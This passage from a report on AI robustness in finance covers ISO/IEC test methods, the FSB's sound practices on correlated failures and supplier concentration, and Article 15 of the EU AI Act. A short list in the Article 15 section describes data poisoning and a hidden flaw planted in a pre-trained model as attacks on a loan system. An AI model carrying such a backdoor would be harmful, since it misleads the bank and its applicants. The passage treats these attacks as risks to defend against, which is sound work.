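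The probability of violation is meant for failures too rare to find by simple sampling. If one altered application in a million flips the decision, a tester would need millions of samples to see a few flips. One of the methods in the draft, multi-level splitting, breaks the search into stages. The tester first estimates how often a random change brings the score a little closer to the cut-off. Starting from those cases, the tester then estimates how often a further change brings it closer still, and repeats this until the score reaches the cut-off. If there are six stages and each has a probability of one in ten, the overall probability is one in a million, but each stage needs only a modest sample.

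The draft also describes measures based on how well a network separates its data and on the curvature of its outputs, but recommends them only for comparing models.

Finally, the tester decides that the system is robust for the tested property if the measured value is below the threshold, though the system could still fail for another property.

For adversarial examples, the draft proposes measuring how often a model errs when an attack can change inputs by up to a fixed amount. It names several attacks but does not require more than one, so a bank could train against one attack and get a misleadingly good result, as Niewzwaag and colleagues demonstrated.

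### Robustness through a fallback

Under the Part 3 draft, a system may also achieve robustness by organisational means, for example by recognising an unfamiliar input and handing it to a person. In that case, the tester measures how well the system recognises such inputs.

TS 25058 recommends that a system trigger a backup workflow when its model's confidence is too low. The backup could be a manual queue or a simpler statistical model, such as the bank's scorecard. The guidance also recommends stress tests with rare and abnormal events to find the conditions under which a system fails.

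The weakness is in the trigger for handing over to the backup. TS 25058 calls for confidence scores that match the model's real uncertainty, checked on test data. But calibration is one of the first things to fail when conditions change, as Shoeibi and colleagues found with the LendingClub loans. In a recession, a model could be wrong more often without its confidence scores falling, and the backup would not start. A bank would be safer with a second trigger that did not depend on the model, such as a rise in unemployment.

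### A statistical example

In a hypothetical example, a bank allows its loan model to lose up to 5 percentage points of accuracy in a recession. The model is right on 90% of 10,000 ordinary cases and on 86% of 1,000 cases from a past recession. The drop is 4 points, so the model is robust under the draft's rule.

But the bank has only a sample of recession cases, and another sample would have given a somewhat different answer. The standard error of the drop, which measures this variation, is

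√(0.90 × 0.10 / 10,000 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0114, or 1.14 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 1.8 to 6.2 points, so the true drop could easily be above 5. If it were exactly 5, the bank would measure a drop of 4 or less about one time in five.

Part 1 calls for an appropriate statistical test before the decision, which would expose the problem, but the decision rule in the Part 3 draft compares only the measured drop with the threshold. A stricter bank would require the whole interval to be below 5 points, which would take about 7,100 recession cases with the same accuracy figures. Adding ordinary cases would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller recession sample.

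Even 7,100 cases could mislead, because the calculation treats borrowers as independent. Borrowers in one recession face the same falling house prices and often the same failing employers. The bank has observed only one recession, no matter how many borrowers it has data on, and the next may be different.

Accuracy is also a poor metric here. Suppose 10% of borrowers default in ordinary times and 14% in the recession. A model that predicted everybody would repay would be right 90% and 86% of the time, the same figures as above. It would pass the robustness test while being useless. Measuring the share of defaulters the model identifies, or its calibration, would reveal this. The draft requires metrics appropriate to the task, but the bank has to recognize that accuracy is not appropriate here.

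### A formal example

A formal method starts with a mathematical description of the system and a precise requirement. It ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

For a simple model, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a hypothetical bank calculates

score = 0.8 × income − 0.5 × debt + 0.3 × payment history,

with each input on a standardised scale, and approves applicants above a cut-off. One applicant clears the cut-off by 0.4. How much could the inputs change without reversing the decision?

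In the worst case, income and payment history fall and debt rises. If each changes by *e*, the score falls by 0.8*e* + 0.5*e* + 0.3*e* = 1.6*e*, which reaches the margin of 0.4 when *e* is 0.25. The applicant is therefore still approved if every input changes by less than 0.25. This calculation covers infinitely many altered applications without testing any of them.

A statistical test can give a different result from a proof. Suppose the bank wants stability for changes of up to 0.3. The proof fails because moving all three inputs by 0.3 can lower the score by 0.48, enough to flip the decision. If a tester instead drew the three changes at random from that range, the decision would flip only about once in 300 draws, and the model would pass with a critical probability of 1%. The relevant result depends on what causes the changes. Typing errors are more or less random, so one flip in 300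 may be acceptable, but a fraudster would choose the worst case.

Even for this simple model, the guarantee is local, meaning that it holds for only one applicant. If an applicant clears the cut-off by 0.08, the decision withstands only changes below 0.05, and near the cut-off a tiny change will always flip it. A global property, such as higher income never lowering the score, would have to hold for all possible inputs. This one clearly holds here because the weight on income is positive.

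A model can also be perfectly stable and still be wrong, for example if it rejects every applicant. The proof also does not cover the main danger in a recession, which is that applicants with the same income, debt and payment history as before may now be more likely to default. No proof about altered inputs can detect that change. To test for it, the bank needs data from a recession, or at least a plausible simulation of one.

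### Why proofs are harder for large networks

In the linear score, each input pushes the result in one direction, so the worst case is easy to find. A neural network has units that switch on and off. In a common design, a unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed on/off pattern, the network is linear and the calculation above works. But a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Small input changes can reach only some of these, but a solver (a program that searches for an exact answer) has to account for every pattern they can reach.

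Abstract interpretation avoids this search by tracking ranges. If an input lies between −1 and 1, a unit that replaces negative values with zero outputs a value between 0 and 1. If two identical units receive this input and the next layer subtracts one output from the other, the true result is always zero. A method that tracks only ranges gives a result anywhere from −1 to 1, because it does not record that the two outputs are always equal. Over many layers, the ranges can become so wide that they include both approval and rejection, and the result is inconclusive even if the network is stable.

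Part 2 says that formal methods can have trouble with scale but apply to all types of neural network. By 2025, verification tools such as α,β-CROWN could handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, typically by proving that small changes to one image would not alter its label. A credit network with a few dozen inputs is much smaller, so a bank may find it harder to state a requirement worth proving than to prove it.

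### Language models and agents

A bank might also use a language model to extract an applicant's income from payslips. The same tests work well here because the output is a single figure. The tester can scan a payslip at an angle, reorder its lines or add a typo, and check that the figure stays the same. Several examples in the Part 3 draft involve text, such as swapping neighbouring letters or adding a random web address to a social media post.

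Robustness is harder to test with free text. If the model writes letters explaining rejections, two differently worded letters can be equally good, so it makes little sense to require identical outputs. The tester has to judge whether the meaning changed, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong, whether a person or a program makes it. A formal proof would need an agreed mathematical definition of "explains the decision accurately", and none exists. The domain is also hard to describe. Part 2 gives maximum sentence length as an example of an attribute that could describe it, but sentence length is of limited use for describing what customers will write.

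For agents, the natural property to check is reachability, meaning whether the agent could ever reach a bad state, such as sending out a loan offer before the credit check. The Part 3 draft recommends statistical tests of reachability only where the range of possible outputs is small, because a sample can miss the sequences that lead to the bad state. An agent that can write any text or run any code has far too wide a range. A bank could narrow it by allowing the agent only a few actions or, more simply, have separate software block any offer without a completed credit check.

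Counting failures still works for agents, but rare failures take many runs to rule out. If an agent completes 300 independent test tasks without a failure, the bank can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agent that handles 10,000 applications a day could still fail on nearly 100 of them.

Testing is also harder when a supplier can update the model. One case in ISO/IEC's working paper on reliability is a system that uses the latest version of a commercial language model. Newer versions are better overall, but some updates have broken the system by changing the format of the model's output, and the user does not know when the next update will come. The Part 3 draft requires fresh tests as a network learns, but a bank that uses a supplier's model may not know that it has changed. The bank could ask the supplier for a fixed version, or rerun its tests on a schedule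 and record how often an update breaks something.

A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, may fill some of these gaps. Its overview of testing AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025) recommends choosing tests according to risk and lists companion parts on verification and validation, red-teaming, and generative AI systems that turn text prompts into text. The part on generative AI is the most relevant to a bank's document reader. The overview does not mention a part specifically for agents.

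## The Financial Stability Board, the Basel Committee and other global financial bodies

A bank that ran all of these tests would know how its own loan model performs in a recession, but not how many other banks rely on the same model or supplier, or what would happen if those banks all ran into trouble in the same week. The global bodies that coordinate financial supervision deal with that problem.

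The G20 group of large economies created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders (Martin, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, 2026). The FSB works with specialist bodies for banking (the Basel Committee), insurance (the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, or IAIS) and securities markets (the International Organization of Securities Commissions, or IOSCO). The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, hosts several of these bodies and runs the Financial Stability Institute, which helps supervisors apply the agreed standards.

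None of these bodies has legal power over firms. The FSB states in its reports that its decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations". Its texts reach firms through its members, national authorities that can turn them into rules, guidance or inspection questions. Often the same people hold both international and national roles. When the GFMA (2026), an association of large financial firms, commented on the FSB's work on AI, it wrote to Michelle Bowman, who also heads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, and to Ho Hern Shin of Singapore's financial regulator. The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England.

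The global bodies also draw on national and regional guidance. The FSB's advice on testing AI cites British, European, Japanese, Canadian and American guidance, so a bank may recognise much of it. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes the advice as a consolidation of what major regulators already expect, and as likely to influence supervision.

### The Basel Committee, the IAIS and IOSCO

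The Basel Committee's 2021 principles for operational resilience apply to any technology, so they cover AI without mentioning it specifically. For AI, their most useful requirement is that banks map the "internal and external interconnections and interdependencies" behind each critical operation. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests that supervisors use these maps to find the AI services that critical operations depend on. For consumer lending, the map would show the loan model, the credit bureau's feed and the cloud service that runs both. The Committee also examined the risks of generative AI in a 2024 report on digital finance, and consulted that year on principles for managing suppliers.

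The IAIS published an application paper on supervising AI in July 2025. Such papers explain how to apply existing insurance principles and do not add requirements. The FSB cites the paper when it lists recent changes to a model or its data as one reason for closer assessment.

IOSCO's March 2025 report covers the uses and risks of AI in capital markets. Market participants told IOSCO they were worried about depending on a few vendors, and IOSCO found too little data to monitor whether AI makes markets move together. IOSCO followed the report with a toolkit for supervisors in May 2026.

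### The FSB's twelve sound practices

In 2024 the FSB identified four main ways in which AI could threaten financial stability: dependence on a few suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyber attacks, and weak models, data or governance. In a 2025 report, it considered how authorities could monitor these risks. Its June 2026 consultation text, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, sets out twelve practices for firms. The final version, published in October, also has twelve, according to *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026).

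The ninth practice concerns performance. The June text defines robustness as "how well the AI performs in new conditions or circumstances", which is close to the meaning used so far. Stability is whether outputs stay reliable over time, including whether the same question gets the same answer on different days. The bank could check this by running the same payslip through its document reader every week. The practice also covers stress testing with extreme inputs or assumptions.

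As in the draft ISO/IEC standard, firms set their own thresholds, preferably before they see any test results. The FSB accepts that thresholds are harder to set for agents, because a tester has to judge the steps an agent took as well as the outcome.

People who did not develop the system should do the independent checks. If the results are poor, the firm may need to update the model, restrict it to less risky work or retire it. One large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business and found that it did not consistently outperform the older model on measures including stability. The training data also did not represent the data the model would receive in use. The bank postponed deployment and kept the older model.

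Other practices deal with resilience:

- Staff should have suitable means of intervening, which may include a "kill switch". This can shut a system down completely or move it by degrees from autonomous to human operation.
- A firm that buys AI for important, high-risk uses should have an exit strategy, such as another supplier or a way to do the work by hand.
- Firms should include AI in their rehearsals of severe but plausible disruptions, and explore joint exercises with suppliers.

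The exit strategy matters because suppliers can change a model without adequate notice, and the FSB warns that returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible.

The FSB calls all this a "menu", to be applied in proportion to a firm's size and the importance of each use. The menu is not binding, but banks must still obey local law.

### How sound models can fail together

The argument that AI poses a system-wide risk begins with the cost of building models. Few financial firms could afford to build a large language model or hire the people to do it, so their choice, the FSB observes, is often between an outside model and no generative AI at all. Many firms therefore use the same few models, which run on the same few cloud services.

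Each firm then tests its own system, and each system passes. Even tests carried out honestly can miss the risk that many systems will fail together. Suppose ten banks each have a loan model that fails badly in one year out of twenty. If the failures are independent, five or more models will fail in the same year only about once in 16,000 years. If all ten banks use the same model and it fails at every bank at once, they will all be hit together once in twenty years. Each bank's record is the same in both cases, so no bank can discover the difference by testing its own model.

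Real banks were never independent of one another. A recession hits all their borrowers, and in 2008 banks failed together even though modern AI played no part. The concern is that shared models remove some of the remaining variety, such as one bank's lenders being more cautious than another's.

Firms' reactions affect one another. Suppose twenty funds hold the same bond, and each uses a model that sells after a 5% fall. The rule looks safe when tested on past prices, because one fund's sale lowers the price by only 0.5%. If all twenty sell and the effects add up, the price falls by another 10%, which the test misses because it treats the market price as given.

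Lending can work the same way. When Upstart's model tightened credit in 2025, applicants could try other lenders. If a dozen large lenders had used the same model, many applicants would have had nowhere else to borrow. Some who needed to refinance would have defaulted, and those defaults would have seemed to confirm the model's high estimates of risk.

Firms can also fail at the same time when a service they share stops, even if all their models are accurate. The FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* gives two examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted services in multiple countries. A later Google Cloud failure in London interrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at Revolut, and disrupted services at several other financial firms. AI services run on the same kind of infrastructure, though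 neither incident was an AI failure.

A fallback that works for one bank may not work for all of them. If every bank plans to switch to the second-largest supplier, that supplier may not have enough capacity. It may also rent its computers from the same cloud company as the first. The simple scorecard is a better fallback in this respect if the bank can run it on its own machines.

Attackers could cause simultaneous failures deliberately. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (August 2026), Bailey warned about the most advanced AI models, which can help attackers find and exploit software flaws. Bailey called this cyber risk the "most immediate concern" and, as Martin reports, asked firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". The sound practices only partly address this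 risk. They recommend faster patching and layered defences, but the FSB did not develop them for the risks of frontier models, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026).

### How concentrated the suppliers are

The best published figures come from surveys of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The FSB summarises these surveys.

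| Measure | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses that third parties implemented | 17% | 33% |
| Top three model providers' share of all providers named | 18% | 44% |
| Top three cloud providers' share | not given | about 75% |
| AI uses built on foundation models (large, general-purpose models) | not given | 17% |
| Third-party uses that firms rated highly material | not given | about 16% |

Dependence on suppliers is clearly growing, but the last row makes this less alarming, because most of what firms bought in 2024 was not yet essential to them. If a third of AI uses came from third parties and 16% of those were highly material, only about 5% of all uses were both.

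The 44% is also easy to misread because it is a share of the names firms gave as their main providers, so a company whose model summarises meetings can count as much as one whose model makes loan decisions. Firms also judged for themselves what was material, and may not know what their suppliers depend on. When banks buy a model and then modify it, some report it as third-party and others as their own.

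Evidence from elsewhere is similar but less detailed. In a 2024 survey by FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, over 90% of firms using AI used chatbots from AI companies, and many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside providers for their AI. The FSB found little sign that authorities had examined in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service, which largely determines how much harm a supplier's failure would do.

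These figures are now two years old, and the FSB believes that adoption has accelerated since. Concentration may have risen or fallen. Open-weight models, which firms can download and run themselves, have improved. They reduce the risk of a common outage much more than the risk of common mistakes, because a bank that runs its own copy does not need the developer's service to keep lending, but banks that download the same model still share its errors.

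Supplier concentration can also have benefits. A large cloud company may keep its service running better than a small bank could, and the FSB notes that a firm with too many suppliers can struggle to manage them. Concentration may therefore make failures less frequent, though each one would affect more firms.

### Whether AI makes firms act alike

There is much less evidence for the other half of the argument, that firms with similar models will buy, sell or lend alike. The FSB found "little empirical evidence" that AI-driven correlation affects market outcomes. No direct measure of this correlation exists, and only a few authorities collect relevant data.

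In a 2024 working paper that the FSB cites, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices were all associated with ChatGPT outages. This suggests that enough investors use the service for its absence to affect markets. It does not establish that ChatGPT leads them to make the same trades, since people can use the same tool to reach opposite conclusions.

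Autonomy would increase the risk, because no person would pause before a sale. In June 2026 the FSB saw little evidence of generative AI trading fully autonomously, though firms were exploring agents that scan news, generate signals and prepare orders. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how large it is. Few authorities are looking for evidence, so its absence is only mildly reassuring.

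### Existing rules or new ones?

Most of the authorities that the FSB consulted want to keep technology-neutral rules, which apply to a task however a firm performs it. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Few had issued guidance specific to the governance of AI models. In follow-up interviews, authorities said they planned to rely on existing frameworks unless AI-specific ones became necessary. The survey was mainly about monitoring, so it is not a full count of AI rules. The FSB also notes the difficulty of agreeing on what counts as AI, citing the Financial Stability Institute's December 2024 review of AI regulation in finance.

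That difficulty is an argument for technology-neutral rules. If banks had to test only AI models for recessions, a bank could avoid the duty by using a model just outside the definition of AI, although a traditional statistical model can be just as wrong about defaults. Neutral rules also do not need rewriting whenever the technology changes. The GFMA makes the industry's case for rules that are both technology-neutral and non-prescriptive. These are separate requests, since a rule requiring every credit model, AI or not, to pass a specified recession test would be neutral but prescriptive.

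Critics can point to problems that older rules did not anticipate. A bank validating a conventional model can usually inspect its data and formula, but the developer of a pre-trained model may disclose neither. General incident reports may not show whether AI caused a failure. The FSB acknowledges that some authorities may find it hard to assess such risks fully under a neutral approach. Oezcan (2025), of the FSB's secretariat, argued that existing frameworks address many of the vulnerabilities but that more work is needed because of gaps in the data.

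The technology-neutral approach looks adequate for a single bank's loan model if supervisors apply it firmly, because robustness to a recession is the same property whether the model is a neural network or a formula. Correlated failure is harder to address, mainly because most rules apply to one firm at a time. Under the twelfth sound practice, for example, each firm is expected to manage its own concentration of suppliers, but a bank cannot see which suppliers its competitors use. A new AI rule addressed to individual firms would have the same problem.

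Supervisors can monitor AI use across firms, and the FSB proposes indicators such as the number of firms that use each widely used model and the number of critical services that depend on one provider. Tracking these indicators would require regular data, but fewer than half of the authorities surveyed collected data on AI at least once a year. Financial supervisors also lack authority over many AI suppliers, although the EU and the United Kingdom have created powers to oversee critical ones directly.

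## Article 15 of the EU AI Act and its application to credit scoring and insurance

The EU's AI Act applies to the companies that supply AI and to the banks and insurers that use it. Under Article 2, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a supplier that sells into the EU must comply even if it is based elsewhere. Article 15 contains the Act's robustness requirement, which covers only high-risk systems. From December 2027 it will be legally binding for credit and insurance models, unlike any of the international texts.

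### The five paragraphs of Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the article's text. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A bank that builds its own loan model is its provider.

Paragraph 1 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and systems must "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate". Under Article 8, the requirements depend on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the appropriate level can rise over time. If most lenders began testing their models on recession data, a bank that didn't would find it harder to argue that its own level was appropriate.

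Article 9, on risk management, is more concrete and requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. The bank might decide, for instance, that its predicted default rates may be off by at most 3 percentage points in a simulation of the last recession. The Act lets the bank choose this figure. The draft ISO/IEC standard on robustness testing contains much the same requirement, but compliance is voluntary.

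Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Tamponi and colleagues read this as acknowledging that such methods are still lacking.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The provider chooses the metrics and the test data, so a vendor of the mortgage model that Tan studied could have declared its AUC from the same-years test and omitted the lower AUC from the crisis test. Article 13, on transparency, makes this omission harder because it requires the instructions to also cover robustness, cybersecurity, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect performance. A vendor that had never tested its model on a crisis would have less to disclose, but it would struggle to argue that a recession was unforeseeable.

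Paragraph 4 contains the main rule on robustness. Systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system itself or its environment, and the provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. The failed credit bureau feed is one such fault. Paragraph 4 allows providers to achieve robustness through backup and fail-safe plans, so keeping the simple scorecard as a backup, which this report has called resilience, would help the bank comply.

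Paragraph 4 covers a recession less clearly, because a recession is not an error, a fault or an inconsistency. However, Nolte and colleagues place distribution shift under the legal term robustness, and Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Act's preamble also mentions unexpected situations. Even on a narrow reading of paragraph 4, a model whose estimates became unreliable in a recession would not perform "consistently", as paragraph 1 requires.

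"As resilient as possible" also looks stricter than "appropriate". Taken literally, it would require a bank to add every available safeguard, whatever the cost. A court would more likely read the two phrases together and allow some weighing of costs, but no court is likely to settle this before the article applies.

The rest of paragraph 4 deals with feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. A bank whose loan model rejects a whole group of applicants could break the loop by lending to some of them anyway. Suppose the model predicts that 25% of the group would default, and the bank lends to 200 of them at random. If 30 default, the bank loses money on those loans but learns that the model overestimated the group's risk, because the observed default rate is 15%,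 with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%.

Article 15's rule on feedback loops may not apply to a bank that freezes its model and trains a new one every January, since no single model keeps learning. But the same feedback loop affects the bank's training data.

Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks, by which "unauthorised third parties" try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's defences must address several kinds of attack that are specific to AI. For the loan model, they might look like this:

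- Data poisoning: a fraud ring repays hundreds of small loans in the names of invented customers, so that the next version of the model trusts that type of customer.
- Model poisoning: someone plants a hidden flaw in a pre-trained document reader before the bank buys it.
- Adversarial examples: an applicant adjusts a stated income until the model approves.
- Confidentiality attacks: an outsider sends the model thousands of queries to extract data about past borrowers.

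Article 15(5) expressly mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which suggests that it covers dishonest applicants, although a lawyer might argue that anyone entitled to apply is not an "unauthorised third party". It does not specify how many attacks a provider should test, so a bank might comply by testing only the attack it used in training, even though Niewzwaag and colleagues found a weakness in such tests.

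### Which financial uses are high-risk

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include two financial ones. One is assessing the creditworthiness of individuals or giving them a credit score. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer loans and mortgages | Yes | The system assesses an individual's creditworthiness |
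| Life and health insurance for individuals | Yes | Annex III names risk assessment and pricing |
| Loans to companies | No | Annex III covers only natural persons |
| Detection of financial fraud | No | Annex III makes an exception |
| Calculation of a bank's or insurer's capital | No | The preamble excludes it |
| Car and home insurance | No | Not in Annex III |
| Trading | No | Not in Annex III |

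The list follows the Act's purpose, which is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not financial stability. A faulty trading algorithm could lose far more money than a faulty loan model, but it does not decide whether someone can buy a home. The fraud exception is harder to justify on these grounds, because an applicant wrongly blocked by a fraud filter is no better off than one wrongly rejected by a loan model.

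Many large banks use the same estimates of default risk to make lending decisions and, with their supervisor's approval, to calculate their capital requirements. Only the lending use makes the underlying model high-risk under the Act, but making the model robust for lending also makes it robust for calculating capital.

A system with a use on the list can still be exempt from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The bank's document reader might qualify if it only copies income figures from payslips. A provider relying on the exemption must document its assessment and register the system. The loan model could not qualify, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile individuals, and estimating someone's ability to repay is profiling.

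Insurers will find it especially difficult to check that a model performs consistently, as Article 15 requires. A lender finds out within a few years whether its borrowers repaid, but a life insurer that sells a 30-year policy may wait decades to learn whether it estimated the customer's life expectancy correctly. By then, new treatments or a pandemic may have changed the death rates that the model learned. The insurer can compare predicted and actual deaths each year, but very few healthy 35-year-olds die. If the model predicts one death per 1,000 customers a year and the insurer has 20,000 such customers, the predicted total is 20 deaths. Chance alone could produce 12 or 28, so the death rate would have to change a great deal before the insurer could detect it from a single year's figures.

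### Providers and deployers

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system its "deployer". A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both provider and deployer. If the bank buys the model, Article 15 binds the vendor, and the bank has lighter duties. The bank must follow the vendor's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. If the bank controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the model's purpose. A bank would probably fail that test if it used a model built for salaried borrowers to assess students. Before first use, deployers of credit and insurance systems must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights.

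A bank that deploys an AI system becomes a provider if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or takes a system that was not high-risk and uses it to score borrowers. Retraining a vendor's model on data about the bank's own customers could be a substantial modification unless the vendor had planned for it in its original assessment.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives more help to a bank that turns a supplier's AI system into a high-risk one. The original supplier must provide adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank access for testing. It now risks a fine if it refuses. None of this applies if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious supplier may well put that in its terms.

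Suppliers of components have a similar duty. If the bank builds a loan system around another company's language model, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the bank needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. It is unclear how a bank that downloads an open general-purpose model would get its developer to sign such an agreement.

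Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article does not require the models to achieve a level of accuracy or robustness for any particular task. Tamponi and colleagues find that the voluntary code of practice for these models also underspecifies robustness. A bank therefore cannot use its supplier's compliance with Article 55 as evidence that its document reader can read crooked scans, and has to test this itself.

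### The postponement to December 2027

Article 15 was due to apply to credit and insurance systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed this to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing late standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. They did not change the wording of Article 15.

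Some credit models will stay outside the rules even after December 2027, because a system already in use by then has to comply only once its design changes significantly. A bank could put a model into service in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting Article 15. It would also have a reason not to improve the model, because a major redesign would trigger the full requirements. A recession would not trigger them, since it does not change the model's design. The amended Act does not settle whether yearly retraining on new data counts as a significant design change, which may be the most important question about the transition for lenders.

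### Supervision and fines

Providers of credit-scoring and insurance systems assess their own compliance, sign a declaration and register the system in an EU database. They do not need outside approval before launch. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside certifier.

After a system launches, the authority that already supervises the bank normally also enforces the Act for AI directly connected with the bank's financial services, though a country may choose a different authority. The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, does not take on this role, but national authorities must send it any findings that matter for its work.

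The main argument for having bank supervisors enforce the Act is that they know credit models well. But they usually focus on whether a bank will lose money, while the Act is meant to protect applicants. A model that becomes too cautious and rejects thousands of people who would have repaid could breach Article 15 without threatening the bank's solvency. Supervisors would have to look for this kind of error, which they have had little reason to do.

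The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, but not of systems that financial institutions provide themselves. If an AI developer sold a bank a credit scorer based on its own language model, the developer would answer to the AI Office and the bank would answer to its national authority for the same system.

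A provider that breaches Article 15 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a deployer that neglects its own duties. For a bank with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. For small and medium-sized firms the lower of the two amounts applies, and the Digital Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A small lender with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. Authorities can also order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, which could harm a lender that depends on one model more than the fine would.

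Proving a breach will often be difficult. After a bad recession, an authority would have to show that the model's robustness had not been "appropriate", and the bank would reply that its competitors' models had failed too. Missing paperwork is much easier to prove. A bank that had set no thresholds before testing, declared no metrics or made no plan for a failed data feed would have little defence. I expect early enforcement to concentrate on such cases.

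### Where the robustness standard stands

Harmonised standards are meant to define for providers what "appropriate" means in practice. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards in ten areas, including one on accuracy and one on robustness. When they publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard creates a presumption of compliance only after this citation, and an authority would then have to rebut that presumption.

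The deadline for the standards moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional package of measures" that the two organisations adopted in October 2025, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They now aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

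Standardization work on robustness is among the furthest behind. The original plan covered robustness and accuracy together in a draft European standard, prEN 18229-2. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's list of major projects, used that number for a standard on transparency and included no part on robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* also uses the number for a transparency standard.

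It reappeared a few weeks later at DIN, the German standards body. DIN's listing for Part 5 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, "Robustness", gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and shows no draft. DIN registered Part 4, "Accuracy", on the same day, so the committee has evidently split the joint document in two. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract is about transparency.

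DIN registered Part 2 in September 2025 and dates the German edition of the draft January 2027, 16 months later. At the same pace, a draft on robustness would appear around December 2027, just as Article 15 starts to apply. The drafters may well be quicker, since they can reuse work on the joint document. But a draft still has to go through public comment, a vote, publication and the Commission's review before it gives anyone a presumption of compliance.

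Standards for other parts of Article 15 are further along. The draft cybersecurity standard went out for comment in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. CEN and CENELEC have also published a quality management standard, EN 18286, which covers how a provider organises its compliance. It does not specify how much accuracy a bank's model may lose in a recession.

The Commission can fill the gap in two other ways. It can adopt "common specifications", which have the same legal effect as a harmonised standard, and the Act requires it to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15. The Digital Omnibus sets deadlines in 2027 for guidance on regulated products and on monitoring after release, but none for the guidelines on Article 15. Separate guidelines on which systems are high-risk were in draft shortly before the Omnibus became law, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy. Those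 guidelines would help a bank decide whether its document reader is exempt, but they would not explain how to test its loan model.

### Is the wording too vague?

Nolte and colleagues find four problems in Article 15. The first is that the AI Act does not define robustness, a new term in EU legislation. The Act borrows the term "cybersecurity" from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines it broadly enough to include accidents as well as attacks, but Article 15 treats accidents as a matter of robustness. A system certified under the 2019 law can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirement, so it is unclear whether the certificate also covers accidental failures. A careful bank has to guard against both accidents and attacks anyway, so the confusion matters mainly to banks that hope to rely on a certificate.

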